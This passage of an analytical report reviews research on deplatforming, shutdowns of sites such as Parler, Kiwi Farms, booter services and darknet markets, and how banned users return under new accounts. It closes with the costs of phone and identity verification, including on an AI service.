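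The claim that banned users are "5 times more active" comes from this study and refers only to activity on Gettr. The users who still had Twitter accounts were active there instead, 69% of them on an average day. So the banned users were no more active on Gettr than similar people were on Twitter, and they may have just done all their posting in one place. Mekacher and colleagues could not see what the banned users had done on Twitter, so they could not compare activity before and after the ban. The study also leaves out people who never joined Gettr, joined under another name, or had no verified account.

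Banned users, who had no Twitter account to go back to, were also slower to leave Gettr. The podcaster Joe Rogan joined in January 2022, bringing many fans, and quit ten days later after criticising the site. Many users then left, including some who had joined months earlier, but the banned users who had signed up in July 2021 did not leave any faster than before.

### Did people change, or did the most committed ones move?

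A community can look more extreme after a ban even if no individual member has changed. Suppose a forum has 90 casual members who each write one post a day and 10 devoted members who each write ten. The average is 1.9 posts a day per member. If only the devoted members move to a new site, the average there is ten, even though they post no more than before.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared activity before and after the move for 8,651 members of The_Donald and 286 Incels who had kept their usernames. The average number of posts per user was higher on the new sites for both communities, but these matched users had been unusually active on Reddit, and individually they tended to post less after moving. Monti and colleagues also found that people usually posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit, though QAnon followers who had left Reddit completely posted about as much as before. So most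 of the apparent rise in activity comes from the more active users being the ones who moved. Some of the 87% of incels.co users whom the researchers could not match may not have cut back, since the site's high total output is hard to explain if everyone there was posting less.

Displacement can still be harmful, since thedonald.win kept most of the subreddit's activity with about half as many people. But the ban didn't make most of the users who moved more prolific.

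Selection can't explain the rise in toxicity, because it appeared in the same people after they moved. Among matched members of The_Donald, the toxic share of each person's posts rose by about 32%. That figure includes only people with at least one toxic post both before and after the move, so it leaves out anyone who stopped or started being toxic. Among people who moved to Voat, the share of messages that were toxic rose from 21% to 30% for r/GreatAwakening members and from 29% to 36% for r/fatpeoplehate members, and toxicity on Voat stayed higher for up to two years.

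People write differently where nobody deletes their posts or threatens their account, so this isn't necessarily radicalization. Someone who held back slurs on Reddit can use them on Voat without having changed their views. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that toxicity rose at The_Donald because Reddit's moderation was gone. It also matters who else is on the platform. Mekacher and colleagues found little increase in toxicity on Gettr over time, and people who used both Gettr and Twitter were more toxic on Twitter, where they could insult political opponents who were mostly absent from Gettr.

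The best test comes from people who were already using Gab, which has looser rules, before Twitter suspended them. Mitts (2021), in *Banned*, identified 30,444 Gab users with active Twitter accounts under the same name and tracked when Twitter suspended any of them. Software trained on 124,000 hand-labelled posts measured hate speech. Using difference-in-differences, Mitts found that people's hate speech on Gab rose after Twitter suspended them, relative to people who kept their accounts. The suspended users had joined Gab before their suspension, and its rules hadn't changed for them, so neither looser rules nor the choice to join Gab explains the rise.

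It still doesn't prove that the suspensions made them more hateful. They may have posted on Gab what they would otherwise have posted on Twitter, in which case their total output of hate could have stayed the same or fallen. Mitts also assumes that the exact timing of suspensions was arbitrary. If Twitter tended to suspend people as they were getting angrier, their posts on Gab would probably have got worse anyway. Together, these studies are evidence that some banned people behave worse on the sites they move to, but much weaker evidence that being banned changes what people believe.

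### What new arrivals did to Voat

People who move to a new platform can also make it worse for its existing users. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) examined six ordinary Voat forums, including those for jokes, games and technology, through four waves of Reddit bans between 2015 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, average toxicity in these forums doubled from about 0.12 in late 2015 to over 0.24 by mid-2018, then levelled off. It more than doubled in Voat's joke forum, while Reddit's equivalent stayed flat. Voat's technology forum ended up barely more toxic than Reddit's.

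Few of the newcomers became prominent. In most months, fewer than 5% of them had as many connections as the top tenth of established users. But they made up 60–80% of active users in most periods, and at first they replied mainly to each other, so the older members' habits had less and less influence. The later QAnon arrivals mostly kept to their own forums. By then, many of the established users in the general forums had arrived after earlier bans, and the higher toxicity had become normal.

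Tomašević and colleagues could not track individuals from Reddit, so they counted everyone who appeared after a ban as a newcomer, including people who found Voat on their own. Voat advertised light moderation, so it might well have become nastier without any bans. The numbers were also small by Reddit's standards. The six forums had 11,267 regularly active users just after the r/fatpeoplehate ban, when the rush crashed Voat's servers, but the number soon settled between 2,000 and 3,000. Reddit's joke forum alone averages about 250,000 a month.

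### How much attention is left

A user's behaviour on Gab or Voat matters less if hardly anyone sees it. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) measured attention by counting Google searches for banned people and views of their Wikipedia pages. These measures work wherever the person has gone, so the study did not need to match accounts across platforms. It covered 165 bans of 101 influencers by Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube between 2016 and 2021. The comparison group was influencers whom platforms would ban later.

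Attention to the banned people jumped in the month of the ban and then declined. After 12 months, searches for them were an estimated 63% lower than they would have been without the ban, and views of their Wikipedia pages were 43% lower. The ranges of error are wide (46–75% for searches and 24–57% for Wikipedia), but neither includes zero. The effect was larger for people who had been well known a year before the ban and for those banned for spreading misinformation.

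About a third of the bans were temporary, and those reduced attention too. The researchers found no significant difference between temporary and permanent bans, and suggest that people who get their accounts back may behave more carefully to avoid a harsher penalty. But the data are too noisy to show that the two kinds work equally well. Searches after a temporary ban could plausibly have been from 46% lower to 135% higher than after a permanent one.

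Platforms often ban someone after a scandal, which could distort estimates of the ban's effect. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a scandal can only increase attention, so the true effect of the bans must be at least as large as their estimate. This is a bit too confident, because people can also lose a television slot or a book deal over a scandal, and attention to them might then fall without any ban.

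The bigger limitation is that these figures mostly measure the general public's curiosity. Devoted fans already know where to find their favourite influencer, so they don't need to look up a Wikipedia page. The researchers similarly distinguish people who come across an influencer by chance from people who seek one out, and suggest that bans mainly remove the chance encounters. This would explain why another team found the opposite for a whole site of devoted users. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) found that overall activity on fringe social media rose when the far-right network Parler went offline in 2021.

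The same distinction reconciles most of the findings about individuals and communities. An influencer might have a million viewers, 50,000 of them devoted. After a ban, the 950,000 casual viewers stop seeing the videos, because they only saw them when a platform recommended them. The 50,000 follow the influencer to a new site, where the average viewer is more committed and comments more, and nobody is around to object. Total reach has fallen by 95%, and the remaining audience looks more extreme. Losing the casual viewers helps a lot against propaganda aimed at the general public, but does little to hinder a plot that needs only a dozen committed people.

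### How groups choose a destination

Organised groups need an audience, so they don't automatically go wherever the rules are loosest. Tamar Mitts studied 114 militant and hate organisations on 67 platforms for the book *Safe Havens for Hate*. Olaizola Rosenblat (2025) explains in *Whack-a-Mole No More*, a review of the book, that groups look for a platform lenient enough to leave their material up but big enough to be worth using.

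Mid-sized platforms with lax enforcement can be attractive because a video may get more views there than on a larger or smaller site. As an invented example, suppose a group posts a recruitment video on three sites. On a site with 100 million users, moderators delete it within an hour, after 2,000 views. A site with 50,000 users leaves it up forever, but only 500 people watch it. A medium-sized site with lax enforcement leaves it up for months, and it gets 50,000 views. Governments can add to the appeal of mid-sized platforms when they impose the strictest duties on the largest ones. Telegram, for example, has stayed just below the size at which the European Union's toughest rules apply.

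Losing a large platform's audience can hurt a banned group. Britain First, a British hate group, had over 1.8 million Facebook followers before its 2018 ban, and Mitts notes that it could not attract nearly as many on Gab and Telegram. Groups therefore try to stay on the big platforms by toning down their language there and posting the explicit material elsewhere. QAnon supporters, for instance, used the harmless-looking hashtag #SaveTheChildren on Twitter.

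According to the book, when several platforms adopt similarly strict rules, extremist groups face more bans and struggle to keep official accounts open, though their supporters continue to spread material through unofficial accounts. Olaizola Rosenblat asks whether uniform rules might also deepen resentment among people who already distrust the platforms. There is also a risk of censorship if undemocratic governments gain influence over the databases that platforms share to identify banned material.

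One weakness in the evidence for this account is that Mitts judged how strict each platform was by counting the kinds of content its written rules prohibited, and some companies barely enforce their rules. Groups also choose platforms for reasons other than size. The Islamic State, for example, moved to Telegram partly for its encryption and privacy. And some platforms offer both a large audience and light moderation, as Olaizola Rosenblat points out about X under Elon Musk. This matters for attempts to align platforms' rules, because if nine large platforms tighten theirs and a tenth doesn't, a banned group can move to the tenth and keep much of its audience.

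## Shutting down whole sites and illegal online services

The bans described so far removed people from platforms that kept running. Sometimes a company or the police shut down the whole site instead, and everyone who used it loses it at once, whether or not they broke a rule. This is more like withdrawing a tool than silencing a speaker. In most cases researchers have measured, activity recovered within weeks or months, even though a shutdown seems like the harshest measure available.

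### Parler

On January 11, 2021, five days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a far-right social network with about 2.3 million daily users. Parler stayed offline until it reopened with another host on February 25. Overall use of fringe sites rose in the meantime, but the attack could have caused the increase by drawing new people to all of them.

To separate the two explanations, the 2023 study of Parler by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used two panels run by Nielsen, which pays people to let it track what they do online. One had about 77,000 desktop users and the other about 36,000 mobile users. The software recorded visits to every site on the researchers' list, so they didn't have to match usernames and could count people who read without posting.

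The study compared people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with people who had spent that long on other fringe sites, such as Gab or Rumble, but not on Parler. After the two groups were matched on background and earlier activity, the sample included 135 Parler users on desktop and 209 on mobile. Relative to the comparison group, Parler users' chance of visiting another fringe site on a given day rose by 10.9 percentage points on desktop and 15.9 on mobile. Their chance of visiting Parler fell by 7.4 points on desktop and 17.6 on mobile. The change for all fringe sites together, including Parler, was small and not statistically significant.

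The rise on other sites may be slightly exaggerated. People were put in the comparison group because they were active on those sites in December, and people chosen for being active in one month tend to be less active later. The figure for all fringe sites is more reliable, because both groups had been using such sites. But it relies on a few hundred people, so the study could have missed a modest fall in overall use. The study also counted visits, not what people read or wrote, so a visit to Telegram may have been just a chat with a relative.

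Parler's users didn't lose much when it closed, because several similar sites were already open and free to join. Enough users moved to those sites, and were active enough there, to replace the lost activity on Parler. Total harm therefore fell only if each visit to those sites did less harm than a visit to Parler, which nobody measured.

### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members harass individuals, often transgender or autistic people, and publish their private details. In August 2022 a member falsely told police in Canada that a transgender activist had committed murders, which brought armed officers to her home. She responded with a Twitter campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum. Cloudflare protects websites from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic until it stops working. Kiwi Farms has many enemies and needs that protection to stay online.

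Cloudflare gave in on September 3, twelve days after the campaign began. *No Easy Way Out*, by Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, describes what happened next. The forum switched to a Russian competitor, DDoS-Guard, which dropped it two days later, and then to a third firm, which stopped serving it on September 15. The forum went offline for a week in late September and again in late October, after Zayo, one of only about 15 top-level internet carriers, blocked it. It was back by October 30. At the end of the year, its posts, active users and traffic were about half what they had been before the campaign.

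While the forum was down, members talked in its Telegram channels. At times in early October and November, the forum and its channels together carried more messages than the forum alone had before the disruption. Members quickly returned to the forum whenever it reopened, and the channels gradually became quieter. The researchers found no significant rise in posts on its main rival, Lolcow Farm.

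The study divides members into a core 9%, who had written about 80% of the posts, and casual users. About half of the core posted again after September 3, compared with 13% of casual users. These figures exaggerate the campaign's effect because they cover all 57,589 people who had posted since 2013, many of whom had presumably left years earlier. That also explains part of the gap between the groups, since someone who posted twice in 2015 counts as a casual user who left. Core members who stayed wrote about 3 posts a day, down from 3.5, so most of the fall in posts came from people leaving. The publicity also attracted about 1,500 newcomers, who were more toxic than established members for a few weeks and then dropped to the same level.

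Reddit can erase a forum because it holds the only complete copy. The owner of Kiwi Farms had his own copy of the software and ten years of posts, so he could restore the forum on any computer he could connect to the internet. Each company that dropped Kiwi Farms took away one service, and he was skilled and stubborn enough to replace it. When a firm disabled one of his domain names, visitors moved to a spare, and they returned to the main address once it worked again. After the protection companies had all dropped him, he built his own defences against attacks and moved the forum to a hosting company he had founded.

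The campaigners had to persuade another company every time, and they lost interest before the forum's operators did. Their tweets peaked at nearly 900 on August 25, fell below 100 a day within a few weeks, and then almost stopped. The activist tweeted that Kiwi Farms was dead and that she was moving on. At some point after the main study period, activity on the forum returned to its old level, although the forum suffered more outages and spent part of 2023 mainly on the dark web, which requires special software to reach. Nobody has measured whether the campaign achieved its purpose of reducing the harassment of the forum's victims.

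The researchers argue that this kind of shutdown is unlikely to work unless someone stops the operator, for example by arresting him. This would have been difficult because he had publicly condemned false police reports and other crimes committed by members.

### Websites that sell attacks

Websites known as booters sell denial-of-service attacks for a few dollars, or around $20 a month for unlimited use. Customers need almost no technical skill, and many are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Booters are a closer parallel than Parler to an AI model that helps people write malware, because in both cases an unskilled person rents a harmful capability that somebody else could switch off.

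Police in several countries have seized booters' web addresses, arrested their operators and warned their customers. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, measured the effects with honeypots, computers that pose as the badly configured servers booters use to amplify their attacks. They modelled the normal trend and seasonal pattern in weekly attacks between 2016 and 2019, then estimated how far and for how long attacks fell below that level. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, made similar estimates for two later waves of takedowns, using honeypots, data from a network security company and the booters' own attack counts.

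The last column below gives the rough share of a year's attacks that each fall prevented, calculated by multiplying the size of the fall by its length. This assumes that attacks would otherwise have been spread evenly over the year and that customers didn't postpone them.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Weeks it lasted | Share of a year's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 | 7–8% |
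| Court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 | 1% |
| Police seize Webstresser, the biggest booter, and arrest its alleged operators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 | 1% |
| Court sentences a creator of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, October 2018 | 40% | 8 | 6% |
| FBI seizes 15 addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 | 6% |
| Police seize 49 addresses and arrest seven people, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 | 2–5% |
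| Police seize 13 addresses, May 2023 | No clear effect | – | – |

Even the most effective of these prevented less than a tenth of a year's attacks. The table may also overstate the effects, because Collier and colleagues looked for dips in the data and then matched them with events in the news. This leaves out events with no dip, such as the sentencing of the operator of another booter, Titaniumstresser, in April 2017. The researchers conclude that court cases have no consistent effect. The 40% fall after the Mirai sentencing varied widely between countries, and other events may have disrupted the market at the same time. Police action can also provoke revenge. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably because Dutch police had led the operation.

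In December 2022, police took down 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. Attacks fell, but they often decline around Christmas anyway, so Vu and colleagues treat the fall as an upper limit on what the police achieved. Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, typically within a day, and most had changed only the ending of their web address. Police seized 11 booters in May 2023, and all of them returned, typically within two days. Nine of those 11 had already come back from the first wave, so the second wave mostly hit operators who had shown they wouldn't give up.

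The police badly damaged many of the businesses they targeted, and the revived sites received 80–90% less traffic than the originals. But six weeks later, attacks were as common as before. Two large booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves without growing much, and new small ones made up the difference.

Warning customers is much cheaper. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets kept rising. Collier and colleagues think the adverts discouraged people who had never used a booter, since existing customers would have had less need to search for one. But the apparent effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended,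 and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

In 2022 the agency also set up fake booters that warned people who tried to register. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a blog post by Cambridge researchers, explains that the larger aim was to make customers worry that the police might be running the next site they joined. The fake sites attracted only about 7,000 visits in two months. HackForums users seemed more afraid of arrest than five years earlier, but attacks still recovered.

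### Darknet drug markets

Darknet markets are websites, reachable only with anonymising software, where independent sellers offer drugs and other illegal goods for cryptocurrency. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) traced Bitcoin payments on 31 large markets. Of these, 24 closed abruptly between 2013 and 2019, either because police raided them or because their operators stole users' money. Total trade dropped only temporarily each time, as users quickly moved to markets that were still open.

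Police raids on several markets at once have not worked much better. Collier and colleagues cite a study of one such raid, Operation Onymous. The study found fewer active dealers and slightly less drug consumption for around two months, but no lasting effect on trade.

In 2017 police tried to exploit this movement between markets. Dutch officers secretly took control of a market called Hansa, and the FBI closed a larger one, AlphaBay, whose users then looked for somewhere else to trade. Data from the Oxford Internet Institute show that total sales fell when AlphaBay closed, while Hansa's sales more than doubled the following week. The Dutch police then shut Hansa too, hoping that traders would stop trusting any market.

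Many sellers seem not to have been scared by the operation. The Next Web's *Study: Hansa Market takedown really scared online drug dealers* (2017) reports research by TNO, a Dutch institute, on sellers who moved from the two closed markets to a third, Dream Market. Despite the headline, more than half of them took no evasive action. The finding doesn't cover sellers who quit out of fear, so it doesn't show whether the operation reduced trade.

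The most recent big closure caused even less delay. When the market Archetyp went offline in June 2025, sellers reappeared on forums within hours and proved their identities to old customers, according to Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*. Many soon moved to the markets Abacus and TorZon. These sellers could take their reputations and many of their customers with them, unlike an influencer who loses a Twitter account and most of the audience with it.

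Sellers also follow each other to new markets. After the Swedish market Flugsvamp 3.0 closed, its sellers rejected the official successor and moved to Archetyp. *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors* found a link between how much sellers sold per day and when they moved, and forum posts suggested that others followed the most prominent ones. A few respected sellers can thus speed up the move by settling where everyone goes next.

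### Why burglary prevention looks more successful

These results are much less encouraging than those from ordinary crime prevention. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), the source of the 26% and 27% figures given earlier, concluded that displacement is the exception. Two reviewers judged whether each check in the evaluations showed evidence "consistent with" displacement or with benefits nearby. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises readers to treat the percentages as a general guide, because many of the evaluations had weak designs.

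A later review from CREST, a British centre for security research, seems to disagree. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* covers studies published up to March 2021. Of the 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 (55%) found some. Of the 33 that looked for benefits spreading beyond the target, 30 (91%) found them.

This doesn't mean displacement has become twice as common, because Guerette and Bowers counted individual checks, while CREST counted whole studies. If a study looks for five forms of displacement and finds one, it counts as one positive result out of five under the first method and one out of one under the second. The 91% is probably too high as a general estimate, because researchers who expected wider benefits had the most reason to look for them. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a 2014 review of projects in larger areas,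 found no significant overall evidence of either effect.

CREST also found little evidence on changes of method. Two studies of better locks and doors reported that burglars changed tactics, and a study of improved security at sea reported the same about pirates. In the port of Rotterdam, the people involved in cocaine smuggling changed after new security measures were introduced. Port employees began to help the smugglers by bypassing checks or passing on information and access cards.

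The gap between the two fields probably has a lot to do with how long each measure lasts. A stronger door is still there a year later, so a burglar has to deal with it on every visit. A website takedown happens once, and the operator can register another address that afternoon. In this respect, a takedown is more like a temporary police patrol, and CREST notes that some offenders waited when they thought patrols would soon end.

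### What makes a fall last

The longest fall in booter attacks lasted 13 weeks and followed the closure of a HackForums section where customers had compared booters and found new ones. The booters' own websites stayed up, but people had more trouble finding one that worked. The closure may not fully explain the fall, because police had arrested the operators of vDOS only weeks earlier. Still, trouble finding booters fits the visits Vu and colleagues recorded to the web addresses seized in 2022 and 2023. Three-quarters of the visiting internet addresses tried only one seized booter, so many customers may not have known of another.

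Small obstacles can also drive away many customers. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. vDOS probably remained profitable anyway because some customers were willing to take the extra trouble.

How much such obstacles reduce harm depends on who causes it. Suppose a shutdown drives away 87% of casual users and half of the core, as the Kiwi Farms figures suggest if taken at face value, and everyone else carries on as before. If the core does 80% of the harm, about 43% of the harm remains (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.13). If casual users do 80% of the harm, the same shutdown leaves about 20% (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.13).

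An arrest should help more when a site depends on one person's skills, as Kiwi Farms did, than in a market where dozens of competitors sell the same thing. Collier and colleagues leave open whether a takedown needs arrests to work, but point out that an arrested operator can't reopen the site right away. Police usually make arrests and seize sites at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate in the data.

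Police can also repeat a takedown, but the second wave, in May 2023, had no clear effect. The first had already removed the operators who were easiest to scare off, and those who remained had learned to reopen quickly. Two waves are too few to show that more would fail, and nobody has tested continuous pressure. Vu and colleagues think that repeated action could still make booters hard to run on a large scale during school holidays and at Christmas, when demand is highest. A six-week interruption prevents more attacks then than at a quieter time of year.

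## Banned users who return under new accounts

Booter operators came back by registering new web addresses, and banned users can come back by opening new accounts. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), a study of how children get past age checks, describes a 13-year-old who said she made a new TikTok account after losing her old one. In the formula for the remaining harm share, people like her count toward r, the share who return and act as before. But a researcher who tracks accounts sees one user leave and another join.

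### Successor accounts on Wikipedia

*Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) was the first large study of banned users who return under new accounts. The researchers used Wikipedia because it publishes every edit and its moderators investigate "sockpuppets", accounts that one person secretly runs alongside others. By March 2021, the moderators had identified about 19,000 groups of sockpuppets.

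Running several accounts at once isn't ban evasion, so the researchers looked within each group for accounts that followed one another. They paired each banned account with the next account to appear in its group, provided no other account in the group was banned in between. This gave 32,661 pairs. To stop serial evaders from dominating the results, they kept only the earliest pair in each group, which left 8,551.

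They compared the evaders with 55,027 banned accounts that had no known successor. Before their first ban, evaders had typically been active for 18 days and made 15 edits to 7 pages. The other banned users had typically been active for four hours and made three edits to one page. Evaders were also more discreet. They used fewer swear words and half as many sexual words, and only 1–2% had an offensive username, compared with 7–9% of the others. The typical non-evader seems to have been a vandal who lost interest, while many evaders probably wanted to get particular content into Wikipedia.

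Some of this contrast may come from how moderators find evaders. A vandal who makes three edits leaves almost nothing to link to a later account, so the comparison group probably includes evaders that moderators missed.

The typical successor account appeared just under five days after the ban, though some people waited months. It lasted three and a half days and made six edits, so evaders worked faster the second time and moderators caught them sooner. Successors resembled their predecessors mainly in which pages they edited. On a scale from 0 (no pages in common) to 1 (exactly the same pages), the overlap averaged 0.12, compared with 0.0001 for unrelated banned accounts. Successors and predecessors also shared more vocabulary than unrelated accounts did, but their usernames were only slightly more alike than chance would predict.

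In 32% of pairs, the new account lasted longer than the banned one. These users swore a little less than before and chose less similar usernames. But they returned to the same pages slightly more than other evaders did, which suggests their goals hadn't changed.

### How well software can spot a successor

Niverthi and colleagues then trained simple statistical models to help moderators, leaving out usernames, which are easy to change. The table gives most results as an AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen evader above a randomly chosen non-evader. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

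| Task | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Predict whether a banned user will return | AUC 0.78 |
| Tell a successor from a harmless new account after three edits | AUC 0.85 |
| Tell a successor from an unrelated account that also broke the rules | AUC 0.90 |
| Find a successor's predecessor among about 50 recently banned accounts | In the top five 99% of the time |

For the last task, the researchers also report a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97. This is the average of a score that is 1 when the model ranks the right account first, 1/2 when the account is second, 1/3 when it is third, and so on.

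These are good scores, but early detection would be hard to use because most new accounts are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 new accounts are successors. A model with an AUC of 0.85 might catch 57 of them while wrongly flagging 990 (10%) of the other accounts. About 19 out of 20 flagged accounts would then belong to innocent newcomers. Detection would be even harder in practice, because the test paired each new account with a single banned one, while a moderator would have to check it against every recent ban. Niverthi and colleagues say moderators should not punish anyone on suspicion alone.

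Matching a new account to its banned predecessor is more practical. The moderator already knows that the account is a successor, so a wrong guess wastes only a few minutes. But the test always included the right predecessor among the candidates, so it was easier than a real investigation.

### The evaders nobody caught

All 8,551 successors are accounts that Wikipedia identified and banned. The data omit the most skilful evaders, who are still editing, so the typical successor probably lasts longer than three and a half days. The models were also trained on evaders whom moderators had recognised, partly by the kinds of similarity that the models use. The models may do much worse on evaders who change their topics and style.

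Niverthi and colleagues cite a 2020 Reddit estimate that moderators identify only 10% of ban evaders. Reddit must have counted the other 90% by some other means, and it presumably missed some too, so nobody knows how many evaders go undetected.

The pairing method also leaves out people who prepare for a ban by making a spare account, because an account counts as a successor in the Wikipedia data only if it was created after the ban. The 13-year-old in *From Phreaking to Sneaking* described having made a spare account, just in case, before she was banned.

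People who return and behave well are also missing. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) looked at Wikipedia users whose temporary blocks had expired. Some reformed, some broke the rules again and some left, and the outcome was linked to whether they saw the block as fair. A new account therefore doesn't always continue the old harm, and the Wikipedia data can't provide a value for r.

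### Why punishment fails when names are free

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick use a simple game to explain why free accounts weaken bans. In each round, players are paired at random, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. After each round, some players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what any name has done before.

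If nobody can change names, the players can agree to cooperate with everyone except those who broke the agreement in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 point now but loses 2 in the next round, when the new partner cheats in return. If 10% of players leave after each round, a cheater has a 90% chance of still being there to be punished, so the expected loss is 1.8 points, which is more than the gain.

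If new names are free, a player can cheat, keep the extra point and return as a newcomer, with whom everyone cooperates. The expected penalty for cheating drops from 1.8 points to zero. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether if anyone cheats, but then one malicious player or one accidental move would ruin the game for everybody.

A sturdier solution is to put newcomers at a disadvantage. Newcomers cooperate with veterans, who sometimes cheat them, an arrangement Friedman and Resnick call "paying dues". A veteran who breaks the rules has to start again as a newcomer and go through this a second time. If 10% of players leave each round, veterans need to collect dues in about 58% of rounds to cancel the 1-point gain from breaking the rules.

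Honest newcomers face these dues too, because people will cheat unless starting over carries a penalty, and nobody can tell a returning cheat from a real newcomer. If α is the share of players who leave each round, the average score falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), ignoring the effect of mistakes. The score is about 0.95 when 10% leave and 0.86 when 25% do. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does much better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes.

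Dues for newcomers can be mild. On eBay, a seller might make a new buyer wait for a cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer immediately. An AI provider could similarly give new accounts lower limits. But the threat of losing a good reputation only works on people who want to keep using the service. Someone who needs an account for one evening doesn't care about an established user's privileges, unless new accounts can't do what that person came to do.

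Friedman and Resnick also consider an entry fee. Someone who plays for ten rounds earns about 10 points, and the fee must be worth at least 1 point to them to deter cheating. If a poor player values money 100 times as much as a rich one, a fee worth 1 point to the rich player is worth 100 to the poor player, ten times what they would earn by playing. A lower fee would let poor players in, but rich players could then cheat and pay to rejoin.

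They prefer a trusted intermediary that gives each person only one name per community, using cryptography so that even the intermediary doesn't know which name belongs to whom. A ban would then last without exposing anyone's identity. Ford and Strauss also argue that the trouble comes from disposable identities rather than anonymity. They propose handing out pseudonyms at in-person gatherings, where one person can't easily turn up twice.

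Any scheme for keeping banned users out needs some way to tell people apart. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that strangers on a large network can't do this without a central authority, except under unrealistic conditions. For example, if each newcomer has to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of processing power, someone with ten times the power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten people. If newcomers take the test at different times, one machine can pass as any number of people by solving the puzzles one after another. Ban evasion is even easier because it takes only one new identity at a time. A website can act as the central authority, but it still needs to check something that people can't easily get more of, such as a phone number or a passport.

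### When a new account is worth the cost

Suppose an account takes money and time worth c to get, yields a benefit worth b per day, and lasts d days before the service bans it. Replacing it is worthwhile as long as b·d is greater than c. The benefit needn't be financial.

As an invented example, take a spammer who earns $2 a day. The table shows the profit from each replacement account.

| | Account costs $1 | Account costs $5 |
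| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban after 10 days | $19 | $15 |
| Ban after 2 days | $3 | −$1 |

Faster detection and more expensive accounts stop the spammer only in combination. At $1 per account, the service would have to ban the spammer within 12 hours to make replacement unprofitable. At $5, it would have two and a half days. But a scammer who earns $100 a day would keep buying $5 accounts unless the service banned each one within 72 minutes. These measures therefore drive out the people who gain least from abuse, who aren't necessarily the ones who do the least harm.

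Raising the price of an account burdens someone who needs a new one every week much more than an honest user, who pays only once. Over three years, a $5 fee comes to less than half a cent a day.

Faster detection also helps with people who always come back, if returning takes them time. Someone who repeatedly waited 4.8 days to return and was banned again after 3.5 days, the medians for successor accounts on Wikipedia, would be active 42% of the time. If moderators caught each new account in half the time, that would fall to 27%. Faster detection wouldn't reduce the active time of a user who always had a spare account ready, because they could switch to it immediately.

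### What phone checks add to the price

Many services try to make new accounts more expensive by texting a code to the user's phone. Sellers will receive these codes for a fee, so researchers can see what the check costs an evader. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of these prices for over 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia.

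The spammer in the example would barely notice an extra 10 cents. The true cost is somewhat higher because many purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one big seller's codes worked only 21% of the time, while another's worked over 90%. If the buyer has to pay for failures, a 21% success rate makes each working account almost five times as expensive.

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. These rules do little to stop ban evasion on a platform that accepts foreign numbers, because an evader can use a British one. WhatsApp and Telegram display users' numbers, so a foreign number stands out, and verifications for these two apps cost around a dollar.

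Governments have also acted against the sellers. In October 2025, European police raided a network in Latvia and seized about 40,000 SIM cards. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* reports that the network was linked to 49 million accounts. That is over 1,200 accounts per seized card, though the network had probably used other cards before. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers. According to the University of Cambridge, sellers based in Russia kept operating with numbers from other countries.

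### The costs of checking identity

A government document is much harder to replace than a phone number. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks some users for a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. It requires the physical document and rejects scans, photocopies and digital IDs.

This excludes honest people who have no such document or whose document comes from a country that isn't accepted. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (October 2026) reported complaints from people who had lost their accounts after verifying with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason, and nobody has published a count of such cases.

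Other people could pass an identity check but don't want to. Friedman and Resnick point out that online support groups for people with AIDS could not work without anonymity. Someone who wants to ask a chatbot about an illness or a violent partner may also be unwilling to show a passport first. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who people are, but users have to trust the company on that.

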